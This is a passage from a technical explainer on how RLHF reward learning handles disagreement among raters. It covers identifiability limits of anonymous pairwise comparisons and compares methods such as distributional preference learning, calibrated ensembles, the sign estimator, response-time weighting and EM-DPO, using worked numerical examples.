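Maximizing average welfare instead would not protect everyone. In their Community Alignment analysis of 2,387 people, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that both pooled training and the system with the highest average welfare would leave some people worse off than randomly chosen answers would. By default, pooled training determines how preferences are combined, but Shirali and colleagues call this choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

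### When pooling does no harm

If everyone has the same reward gaps, the Bradley–Terry model is correct for the whole population, and the gap fitted to pooled feedback approaches the true one as the data grow. The ranking can still be correct when people differ. In the Pew surveys, the Borda count and the average reward agreed on most questions, and Shirali and colleagues suggest that this is because the political groups often gave similar answers.

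Disagreement also causes little error when preferences are weak. The logistic curve is almost a straight line near zero, so averaging preference gaps before converting them to probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging afterward. If every gap in the joke example were a tenth as large, 70% of people would prefer A by 0.1 and 30% would prefer B by 0.4. The pooled fit would then be −0.048, close to the true average of −0.05. But choices between responses people barely distinguish are mostly noise, so the developer would need many more of them to measure such a small gap.

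Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses by their average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. Raters' random mistakes can fit this condition, but lasting differences in taste do not, because someone who dislikes one joke will probably dislike the next. The condition also fails when some responses, such as information about the Pell Grant, are more divisive than others.

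Lasting differences can be harmless too if they are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that if deviations above and below the average are equally common at every size, the majority on each pair prefers the response with the higher average reward, though a standard reward model fitted to many pairs at once can still be biased. The joke example is far from symmetric, with 70% of people 1.5 units above the average gap and 30% 3.5 units below it.

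A developer may not be able to tell from the pooled choices alone which of these situations applies, because a sharply divided population and a nearly indifferent one can produce the same 51.7% share.

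## What anonymous comparisons can and cannot reveal

More data can settle such a question only if the quantity in question is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Finding two populations that differ in that quantity but would produce exactly the same data proves that it isn't identifiable. Such populations are easy to find for anonymous comparisons, but a little extra information from each person is often enough to tell the two populations apart.

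### Different populations with identical choices

The simplest proof takes two lines. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of a response's features, such as relevance and style, and give each person their own list of weights, b. Suppose half the population has weights b and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −b. If people in the first half have a reward gap of z on some comparison, people in the second half have a gap of −z. The share of all judgments that favour the first response is then

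½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of responses and every b. A bitterly divided population therefore produces the same data as one in which nobody cares either way.

The average gap is zero in both of those populations, so anonymity wouldn't matter to a developer who only wanted the average. In the joke example, however, even the average can't be recovered. If 70% of people have a gap of +1 and 30% have a gap of −4, the joke wins 51.7% of judgments, the same as if everyone had a gap of +0.07. But the average gap in the divided population is −0.5, so the data can't show which answer is better on average.

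Adding more responses does not always help. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small group loves one response and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. Suppose about 19% of people value the special response 4.6 units above each alternative, while the other 81% value it 0.46 units below. Nobody has a preference among the alternatives. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, but on a utility scale from 0 to 1 the special response averages 0.19 and the others 0.08. Any of the responses could be the special one, so a method that gets one comparison from each person can only guess which it is. Populations like this cause the unavoidable distortion of about 2.3 in the previous section.

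### Two impossibility results

Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result (Proposition 5.1). If there are at least two responses and two types of people, and choice probabilities change continuously with the reward gap, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Learning here only means beating a random guess by some fixed margin, using an amount of data that may depend on the average rewards but not on anything else about the population.

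One of their proofs multiplies everyone's reward gap in the joke population by 100, then adds indifferent people until the original group is 1% of the total. Now 0.7% of people have a gap of +100 and 0.3% have a gap of −400, so the average is still −0.5. But the other 99% choose at random, so people prefer the joke in 50.2% of judgments. With a factor of 1,000, they prefer it in 50.02%.

Any other starting population would also end up looking like coin flips. An algorithm that worked for all of them would, when given coin flips, have to return each possible ranking with better-than-chance probability. That is impossible because the rankings' probabilities can't add up to more than one.

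The proof rules out a guarantee for every population, but an algorithm could still do well on most real ones. In the Pew surveys, for example, the Borda count usually agreed with the average reward. The populations in the proof include a few people with extremely strong preferences. A developer may have good reason to think that such people don't exist, but that reason would have to come from information other than the anonymous comparisons.

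Shirali and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.2 that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of the reward gap from anonymous comparisons. This variance measures how much people disagree. It is 5.25 in the joke population and 0 in the population where everyone has a gap of 0.07. An M-estimator chooses the estimate that minimizes a sum of penalties, one for each judgment. Most practical learning methods have this form, including standard reward model training and DPO.

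Each judgment adds its own penalty, so with enough data the total depends only on how often people choose each response. Both populations choose the joke 51.7% of the time, so the method must give the same estimate for each.

### What a linked pair adds

This argument fails when judgments come in linked pairs, because a method can then use two answers from the same person together.

Let p be one person's probability of choosing A, which varies between people. Suppose everyone answers the same question twice, and each answer is a fresh choice with that person's p. The chance that someone chooses A both times is the average of p². If the two answers came from two different people picked at random, the chance of two As would be the square of the average p. Subtracting gives

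average of p² − (average of p)² = variance of p.

In the joke example, the first term is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.018² ≈ 0.374 and the second is 0.517² ≈ 0.267, so the variance of the choice probability is about 0.107. If everyone had a gap of 0.07, the variance would be 0.

A modest sample of 400 linked pairs would show the difference. About 150 people would choose A twice in the divided population, compared with 107 in the uniform one, and chance would usually shift these counts by only about 9.

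People asked the same question twice may remember their first answer. If everyone repeated it, the estimate would be 0.25 in both populations, and the uniform one would look deeply divided.

If the two questions are different, the same subtraction measures whether people's answers to them are correlated. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs to predict the chance that one person gives both answers. They then enter the same comparison twice to get its variance. For the joke, a perfect model would output 0.374 for choosing A twice and 0.143 for choosing A and then B. These add up to 0.517, the pooled share, so that can also be calculated from the model's outputs. If nobody in the training data answered the same question twice, the model has to extrapolate to that case.

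Their corrected version of DPO requires the variance of the reward gap, which they estimate by dividing the variance of the choice probability by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average gap. This approximation works well only when everyone's gap is close to the average. In the joke example, the slope is 0.235 and the estimate is 1.93, far below the true 5.25. The average gap is also unknown, so the method substitutes the gap implied by the language model during training.

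The correction helped in a simulation with three equally common types and 40 possible responses. Ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the result even closer to the best possible one.

The correction does not help in the joke example. At the recommended strength, the solution closest to the uncorrected gap of 0.07 is about 0.12, which is further from the true average of −0.5. The variance shows that people disagree, but not that all the strong feelings are on one side.

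A third linked judgment would supply that information. If there are two types, the chances of choosing A in one answer, in both of two answers, and in all three (0.52, 0.37 and 0.27 here) determine how common each type is and how often it chooses A. The average gap can be calculated from those values.

With many varied comparisons from one person, a developer could skip these calculations and work out that person's weights directly. But Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

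### Asking for the best of three

Chidambaram and colleagues instead recommend showing each person three responses and asking which is best. One answer per person can be enough, and nobody has to link it to anything else.

Asking people to choose among three options can reveal disagreement that comparisons between two options hide. Suppose half of people give short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half give them 4, 2 and 0. Every comparison between two summaries splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose the best of three, the medium summary gets only 12% of the choices because it is nobody's favourite, whereas indifferent people would choose it a third of the time. If everyone's preferences were half as strong, it would get 24%, so its share also indicates how strongly people disagree.

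The general result comes from economic research on how consumers choose between products. In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved that choice shares can determine the whole distribution of people's weights. The proof does not assume that the distribution has a particular shape or that people fall into a fixed number of types. The theorem requires several conditions, as restated for AI feedback by Chidambaram and colleagues.

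- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, and people choose between responses according to the logit formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options. Whether the result extends to more general reward models is an open question.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero. Fox and colleagues show that a tiny range of variation is enough, but the responses in a real dataset are a finite collection of texts and can only approximate this.
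- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see. This is plausible when a company assigns prompts at random. It is doubtful when people write their own, as in Chatbot Arena, because someone who likes detailed answers may also ask different questions.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.
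- Each choice is between at least three responses.

Even if all of this holds, the developer may need an enormous amount of data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that in many models of this kind, some quantities are identifiable only "irregularly", which means that halving the error of an estimate takes more than the usual four times as much data. One of its examples is the share of people who have a positive weight on some feature. A developer who wants to know what share of people prefer longer answers has to estimate a quantity of this kind.

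Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, each with one of three personalities. Thirty percent had the first personality, 30% had its exact opposite, and 40% had a third. Each person made one choice, picking the phrase that suited them best from either two or three options. The options came from a set of 990 short phrases, each scored on one of five personality traits. The researchers then trained a separate language model for each type their algorithm inferred, and measured how often the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices.

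| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Inferred types, best of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Inferred types, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved the predictions for the two opposed personalities, as the theory suggests. But accuracy was still 18 and 19 percentage points below that of models trained with the true labels. The three-way method achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over guessing, which would be 50% accurate. For the third personality, it did slightly worse than the two-way method, and worse than a single model for everyone.

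The comparison is somewhat unfair to the three-way method, because the models with true labels also had a large amount of data. But the test also favoured the method, because the simulated people's rewards really were weighted sums of known features, which is unlikely to be true of real people judging chatbot answers.

### When comparisons between two responses are enough

Anonymous two-way comparisons can sometimes reveal that a single reward function does not fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three separate judgments are as likely to form the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" as the reverse cycle. Shirali and colleagues show that the two cycles can have different probabilities when a population contains two types.

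In the previous section's example with two types and three responses, the probabilities are 11.0% for one cycle and 13.8% for the other. With enough data, a developer could detect this difference and conclude that no single set of scores explains the choices. The developer still wouldn't know whether disagreement caused the difference, because it could also arise if individual people don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

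If the developer assumes there are exactly two types, the comparisons can reveal much more. Five responses give ten pairwise shares for nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each type and the proportion of people who belong to the first type. Four responses would give only six shares for seven unknowns.

Even with enough equations, there can be more than one solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with five or more responses the solution is almost always unique, apart from swapping the names of the types. They used algebraic geometry to show that checking one suitable numerical example was enough to settle nearly all cases, then checked one by computer. They also proved the result for when the developer already knows that the types make up 70% and 30% of people, as in the joke example.

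"Almost always" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so preferences drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of being an exception. Statisticians call a model with this property generically identifiable. Chidambaram and colleagues' population is an exception because its two halves are exactly equal in size and exactly opposite in preference.

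Full rankings contain more information than separate comparisons because each ranking links many judgments by the same person. In the standard model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, a person chooses the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved that two types are always identifiable from full rankings of four or more items. More generally, k types are not always identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer, though the cases where identification fails may again be rare when there are at least six items.

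Zhao and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis that sorted Irish voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Four types are strictly identifiable only with at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well. A developer who sorts raters into types could likewise mistake one possible grouping for the only one.

A developer can also lose information without noticing by splitting rankings into pairs, as in standard reward model training. If many people ranked the same nine responses, the rankings would generically identify up to six types. Identifying them this way requires knowing which pairs came from the same ranking, and splitting discards that information unless the developer records it.

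These positive results are consistent with Shirali and colleagues' Propositions 5.1 and 5.2, which concern only anonymous choices between two responses. Fox and colleagues' theorem uses choices among three responses, and rankings and linked pairs show one person's preferences across several responses.

Zhang and colleagues' result uses only anonymous two-way choices, but it assumes exactly two types and unlimited data. If the number of types is unknown, the exceptions are no longer rare. In any population with some indifferent people, replacing them with an equal number of people split evenly between two opposite preferences would leave every pairwise share unchanged. Their theorem also sets no limit on how much data a developer might need, whereas Proposition 5.1 requires one amount that is enough for every population with the same average rewards.

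Even with three-way choices and linked pairs, it is hard to detect a very small group with very strong preferences when everyone else is indifferent. People will choose each of the three options about a third of the time, and linked judgments will look almost like independent coin flips. A developer still has to assume some limit on how strong rare preferences can be, or collect another signal of strength, such as how quickly people answer.

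## Methods that work without rater identities

Several methods learn from people who disagree without recording who gave which judgment. Anonymous comparisons alone do not contain enough information to determine the average reward, so each method either aims for something else or adds an assumption or more data. The joke example is a useful test because the answer with the joke wins 51.7% of judgments, but the answer without it has the higher average reward.

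### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023. It uses the same pooled comparisons as an ordinary reward model, but the model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In the simpler version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted choice probability is

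P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. Training adjusts the means and the spreads together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the range can have any shape, including two separate peaks.

Comparing a single pair of responses isn't enough to estimate the spreads. In the joke example, the 51.7% share only requires the difference between the means to be about 0.04 times the combined spread, so the difference and the spread could both be small or both be large. Estimating the spreads takes comparisons with many other responses. A response that everyone finds mediocre will usually lose to good responses and beat bad ones, while a response that half of people love and half hate will win about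 half the time against both.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, whose raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data gets no information about which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the means account for. In the version that uses normal distributions, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone and 0.53 for both together. The lower value for the combined data correctly indicates that they mix two standards.

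The researchers then used the spreads to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For the version with evenly spaced scores, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers ranked answers by mean score, but 13.4% when they ranked them by the bottom 1% of the predicted range. This version correctly predicted which answer raters found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from avoiding divisive answers rather than better estimates of the average.

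Avoiding divisive answers can also hurt minorities. A normal distribution is symmetric, so a response that a few people badly need gets a wide spread in both directions, and the bottom 1% of its distribution is low even if nobody strongly dislikes it. Information about the Pell Grant could be penalized this way. The spread also doesn't distinguish lasting disagreement from careless ratings, since both push a response's win rates towards one half.

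Another weakness is that the formula treats the scores of two responses as independent. Suppose two jokes offend the same people, and everyone finds one of them slightly funnier. Nearly everyone might choose the funnier one, but if both scores vary widely between people, the formula predicts an almost even split. To represent this case, a model has to track how people's scores for different responses are correlated.

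Some later methods keep a single score for each response but make smaller training updates where raters disagree, according to the review of related work in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method uses several complete reward functions.

### A few reward functions that match the votes

Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble of weighted reward functions pairwise calibrated if its weights match the raters' vote shares on every pair. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward functions that score A higher should hold 60% of the total weight. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the two shares is at most ε on average.

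Perfect calibration is possible in principle. For ten responses to one prompt, 46 reward functions are always enough, however many people voted. But finding them is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of responses, even if it knows the exact vote shares. The proof shows that such an algorithm could also order the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards, a problem already known to be hard.

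Approximate calibration takes few reward functions. An equally weighted ensemble of k randomly chosen people's reward functions has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k on a pair, where p is the share of the population that prefers the first option. This error is at most 1/(4k). At least one ensemble of size k must do as well as the average, so ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ functions suffice for a mean squared error of ε, whatever the size of the population. A typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01) requires at most 25 functions, and eight functions can achieve about 18 points.

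A small average error can still leave a minority out. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, an ensemble that ignores them is wrong by 5 percentage points each time, a squared error of only 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but it could also remove the reward functions that represent this minority.

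Since nobody knows people's true reward functions, the practical procedure builds the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares rather than the majority's choice.
2. Calculate how far the ensemble's shares are from the raters' shares on each pair.
3. Train another reward model on those remaining errors, add it and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on held-out data stops falling.

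This procedure is not guaranteed to find a good ensemble. The researchers tested it on four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 ratings per pair, though the ratings in the largest dataset came from models rather than people. Ensembles of only two to four reward functions matched vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that always ranks the majority's choice higher could. The gains tapered off at about six functions.

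A function that always sides with the majority is an easy baseline to beat, because it predicts a share of 0% or 100% for every pair, while the average majority in one of the datasets was only 63%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 63% share directly, and the researchers did not compare their ensembles with one. An ensemble, however, adds a set of definite viewpoints. A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function, then let users choose between the models, show several answers, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights.

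These viewpoints may not match those of any real rater. Suppose raters split evenly between short and long answers, and also between formal and casual ones. An ensemble with one function for "short and formal" and one for "long and casual" matches both splits, but so does one with functions for "short and casual" and "long and formal". Vote shares can't show which combinations the raters actually prefer. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to find an ensemble that fits the votes, not to identify the actual groups.

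The votes may also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority vote on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An ensemble trained on all the votes would reproduce the inconsistent answers as if they reflected a point of view.

### Giving each favourite its share

Pooled comparisons can also put an upper limit on the share of people who hold each view. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define a group as everyone with the same favourite response. Anyone whose favourite is A prefers A to every alternative, so A's group can't be larger than A's lowest share in any comparison, which they call u_A. If A gets 40% against one rival, at most 40% of people can have A as their favourite.

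Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each response A with probability u_A divided by the sum of these limits over all responses. In the earlier colour example, pooled training favours red although three of the five people like blue best. The limits there are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green, so the method gives each colour with a probability exactly equal to the share of people who like it best.

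In other populations the limits are too loose. If half of people prefer long summaries to medium and medium to short, and the other half have the opposite preferences, every comparison is a tie. All three limits are then 50%, so the system would write medium summaries a third of the time although they are nobody's favourite. Each group would get its favourite length a third of the time instead of half.

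The method guarantees each group at least a fraction 1/U of its proportional share, where U is the sum of the limits. In the summary example U is 1.5, so the guarantee is two thirds. A developer can calculate U, and so the strength of the guarantee, from the comparisons. No method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in all populations, where M is the number of responses. The method also limits manipulation. A group that makes up 20% of people can get its favourite response at most 60% of the time by lying about its preferences.

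Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons but gave some groups none of their proportional share. The proportional method won only 60% of comparisons, but its worst-served group received 49% of its share on average. The differences were smaller with a language model. When GPT-4.1 simulated groups that preferred different writing styles, the worst-served group got 50% of its share under the proportional method and 38% under DPO. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, it got 14% under the proportional method and 13% under DPO.

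All of this assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If they sometimes choose the other one, the limits on group size can be wrong. In the joke example, 70% of people prefer the joke, but random variation lowers its share of choices to 51.7%, so the method would conclude that the group makes up at most 51.7% of people. The method also ignores how strongly people feel, so it would produce the joke about half the time however much it offended the rest.

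### Changing the loss to follow the majority

A developer can estimate the average reward from pooled comparisons by assuming that disagreement is symmetric. Under this assumption, the majority on each pair prefers the option with the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues built the sign estimator on this assumption.

Standard training doesn't make full use of this agreement. Its penalty is −log σ(g), where g is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Because this penalty depends on the size of g, training fits the reward function to the exact choice shares. When no single reward function can match them all, the fitted one may reverse the order of some responses. The sign estimator instead uses a penalty of 1 if g is negative and 0 if it is positive. Minimizing this penalty means agreeing with the majority on as many judgments as possible.

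In a small example, half of people give detail a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. On average, detail has a weight of 1 and friendliness 0. The two halves differ from this average by equal and opposite amounts, but the second half has weaker preferences and so influences the pooled fit more. If the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, standard training gives friendliness nearly a quarter as much weight as detail. The sign estimator correctly gives friendliness no weight, because the majority always prefers the more detailed response.

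Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the estimator finds the right proportions between the average weights, though not their overall size. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most statistical methods. The exact penalty is impractical to minimize because it doesn't change when scores move slightly, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. The rest of the training pipeline can stay the same.

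In their simulation with 200 AI personas, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the average preference from 12% of comparisons to 8%. The personas were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerated some violation of its assumption. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the preferences by twelve, standard training disagreed with the average preference in 18.2% of comparisons, and the sign estimator disagreed in 11.2%.

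It also did better than a mixture model that knew which judgments came from the same persona and sorted the personas into two, three or five types. This is limited evidence against keeping identities, because each persona gave only five judgments. Real people may also be less symmetric than personas played by a single language model.

The sign estimator gets the joke example wrong because the disagreement is far from symmetric. Most judgments favour the joke, so the estimator, which follows the majority, favours it too, as standard training does. A developer can't tell from the pooled choices whether the disagreement is symmetric, because they would look the same if everyone slightly preferred the joke.

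### How response times reveal strong preferences

One way to recover the average without assuming symmetry is to record how long each choice took. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equal. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology and neuroscience, describes this relationship with a formula.

The drift-diffusion model describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts at an average rate v, the person's reward for A minus their reward for B, and also fluctuates at random. The person chooses A if the total reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first. A more cautious person has a larger b and waits for more evidence. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula when b is ½.

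Decision times contain information that the choices lack. Under the model, offended people in the joke example decide in about half the time of those who enjoy the joke. If the offended people's reward gap doubled from 4 to 8, the share choosing the answer without the joke would rise only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but their average decision time would fall by almost half.

For a single person, or several people with the same preferences, dividing the average choice by the average time gives the reward gap up to a scale factor. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) combines choices and times from several annotators who share one reward function. The same division can fail for people whose preferences differ. In the joke example, it gives a gap of about +0.09, but the true average is −0.5.

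Echenique and colleagues solve this by multiplying each choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) by a weight w(t) that depends on the response time t, then averaging. They derive the only smooth weight function for which a person's weighted choices average to exactly v, that person's reward gap between A and B, whatever v is. The average over the whole population is then the average reward gap, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

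Suppose b is the same for everyone and an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average. With reward gaps on the Bradley–Terry scale, the weights are approximately as follows.

| Time to choose | Weight |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 |
| 4 seconds | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 0.3 |
| 20 seconds | 0.01 |

The method must also estimate b, which it does from the fastest choices. Echenique and colleagues prove that both estimates approach their true values as the amount of data grows. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, a developer can then find the response with the highest average reward. This lowers the distortion to 1, below the minimum of about 2.3 for methods that get one choice per person and no response times.

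In simulations, the error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the response-time method kept improving. The researchers also used real choices from 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted each participant's preferences separately, averaged them, and tested how closely each method could match that average from 5,000 anonymous choices. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the response-time method reached 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.993. This improvement is small, and the problem had only two features.

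### Are online response times clean enough?

Feedback on chatbot answers is a harder case, because people have to read the answers first. In the example above, an extra five seconds of reading would turn a two-second decision into a seven-second one and cut its weight from 8 to about 0.9. Echenique and colleagues correct for reading time that is the same for everyone, but leave open the case where it varies, as it would with answer length and reading speed. They suggest treating the difficulty of long answers as another feature in the reward model, but this does not remove reading time from the measured response time.

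Fast responses cause a different problem, because a careless click after two seconds counts about 26 times as much as a considered choice after ten. Random clicks cancel out on average but make the estimate much noisier, and people who always click the left-hand answer would bias it if one kind of response tended to appear on the left.

People also differ in how cautious they are. If b varies, the method's estimate approaches the lowest value in the population, so a few impulsive raters can determine the value used for everyone. A developer can estimate b separately for groups visible in the data, such as people using different interfaces. Separating a person's caution from the strength of their preference would take more than one judgment from that person, and those judgments would have to be linked.

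Response times seem most promising for short comparisons. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues had little to read and took three to five seconds per comparison. With two long answers, reading could easily take up most of the recorded time, and a rater might also check a fact, consult a chatbot or leave the desk. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, so there is little evidence on whether they remain informative under these conditions. Recording them costs almost nothing, and a developer could test the method by asking some people the same questions repeatedly and comparing the estimates from their repeated answers with those from response times.

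### Comparing the methods

The last column gives the result for the joke example with unlimited data. The response-time result also assumes that the recorded times include only the time spent deciding.

| Method | Extra data | Quantity recovered | Main assumption | Joke example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | None | A range of scores for each response | Scores of different responses vary independently | Slightly higher mean score for the joke |
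| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several raters per pair | The vote share on each pair | Votes reflect firm preferences | 51.7% of the weight favours the joke |
| Population-proportional alignment | None | Upper limits on how many people have each favourite | People always choose what they prefer | Tells the joke 51.7% of the time |
| Sign estimator | None | The ranking by average reward | Disagreement is symmetric | Wrongly favours the joke |
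| Response times | The time each choice took | The average reward gap | Choices follow the drift-diffusion model, with equal caution | Correctly favours the answer without the joke |

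## Grouping raters into types and combining their rewards

When a dataset shows which account gave each judgment, a developer can look for types of people with similar preferences. Suppose for now that nobody shares an account or has more than one, since errors in the account records would carry over into the types the developer finds. The developer still has to infer the types from people's choices, and then decide how much each type's preferences should count.

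### Inferring types with expectation-maximization

To sort accounts into types, the developer needs to know what each type prefers, but learning that requires knowing which accounts belong to each type. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical algorithm, starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two tasks. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with DPO in EM-DPO, which trains one language model per type.

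1. In the E-step, the algorithm calculates the probability γ that account i belongs to type k:

   γ(i, k) = η(k) L(i, k) / Σ η(l) L(i, l), summing over all types l.

Here η(k) is the current estimate of the type's share of accounts. L(i, k) is the likelihood of the account's choices under that type's model, found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices.
2. In the M-step, each type's share becomes the average of its γ over all accounts. The algorithm then retrains each type's model with DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting each comparison by γ(i, k).
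3. The two steps repeat, for five rounds in the published experiments.

In the joke example, 30% of people are offended by the joke and choose the answer without it (B) 98.2% of the time. The other 70% enjoy the joke and choose B 26.9% of the time. If a developer already knew these figures, the E-step would give the following results for someone who answered several such comparisons.

| Recorded choices | Probability that the joke offends this person |
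|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| B | 0.61 |
| B, B | 0.85 |
| B, B, B, B | 0.99 |
| A | 0.01 |
| B, B, B, B, A | 0.65 |

One choice of B leaves a lot of doubt about the rater's type, but four choices remove nearly all of it. In the last row, a single accidental click on A cancels most of the evidence from four choices of B, because offended people almost never choose the joke.

The number of judgments per account is therefore crucial, but only comparisons that the two types would answer differently help, because the others leave the probabilities unchanged.

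EM also has to learn the types' preferences, which the table takes as known. It could not learn them from one answer per person to the joke question. After one round, its estimates would reproduce the pooled share of 51.7% and stop changing, whatever the starting guess.

The starting guess also matters with richer data. If the types' models begin as identical copies, they all fit every account equally well, and EM keeps them identical. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by first clustering accounts according to the texts they preferred, but they acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and can settle on a poor solution.

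The developer must also choose the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several numbers on validation data from every group, but a developer who doesn't know the groups would struggle to collect such data. They chose four types for both datasets, although the simulated people in one had only three personalities.

### How much the inferred types help

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international opinion-poll questions. They simulated 1,500 people from four countries, each answering 32 questions. A simulated Mexican, for instance, supported using the army against drug traffickers with 84% probability, matching the Mexican poll result. The researchers recorded each answer as preferred to another option picked at random.

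The table gives the percentage of choices that the models predicted correctly. For methods that produced several models, the researchers used the one that best fitted each country's test data, which gives those methods an advantage.

| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Simple clustering by preferred texts | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
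| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| True countries known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO helped most for Britain, the smallest group, but did worse than a single model for Indonesia and Mexico. Weighted by the countries' shares of the population, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 73.9% for the single model and 74.8% for models trained with the true countries. Knowing the types could improve accuracy only slightly in this test, and some of the differences may be noise.

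EM-DPO looks better on reward margins, which measure how much higher a model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. Its margins were larger than the single model's in every country, and larger even than those of the models trained with the true country labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within countries, but there was none to find, because all the simulated people from one country drew their answers from the same distribution. The larger margins may only mean that the models were more confident.

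The mixture model that Aouad and colleagues compared with their sign estimator used a different EM algorithm, which assigns each account entirely to one type. With two types, it estimated the average preference better than standard training. With three or five types, its performance got worse. Aouad and colleagues suggest that this happened because each type's model had less data to learn from, or that EM may have settled on a poor solution. Adding types to capture finer differences between people can therefore make the estimate worse when each person has given only a few judgments.

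### Other ways to represent different people

Hard clustering, which assigns each account entirely to its best-fitting type, is simpler than weighting by probability but ignores uncertainty about the account's type. In the joke example, it would put everyone whose only recorded choice is B in the offended type, although 39% of them enjoy the joke.

Shashidhar and colleagues split 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. The clusters' reward models identified the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model, so all three were barely better than guessing. The similarities between workers are also weak evidence of real types. Each worker was represented by eight numbers, and the similarity scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, included 0.80 for one pair and −0.88 for another. But 21 random lists of eight numbers would typically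 produce about two pairs with scores that extreme.

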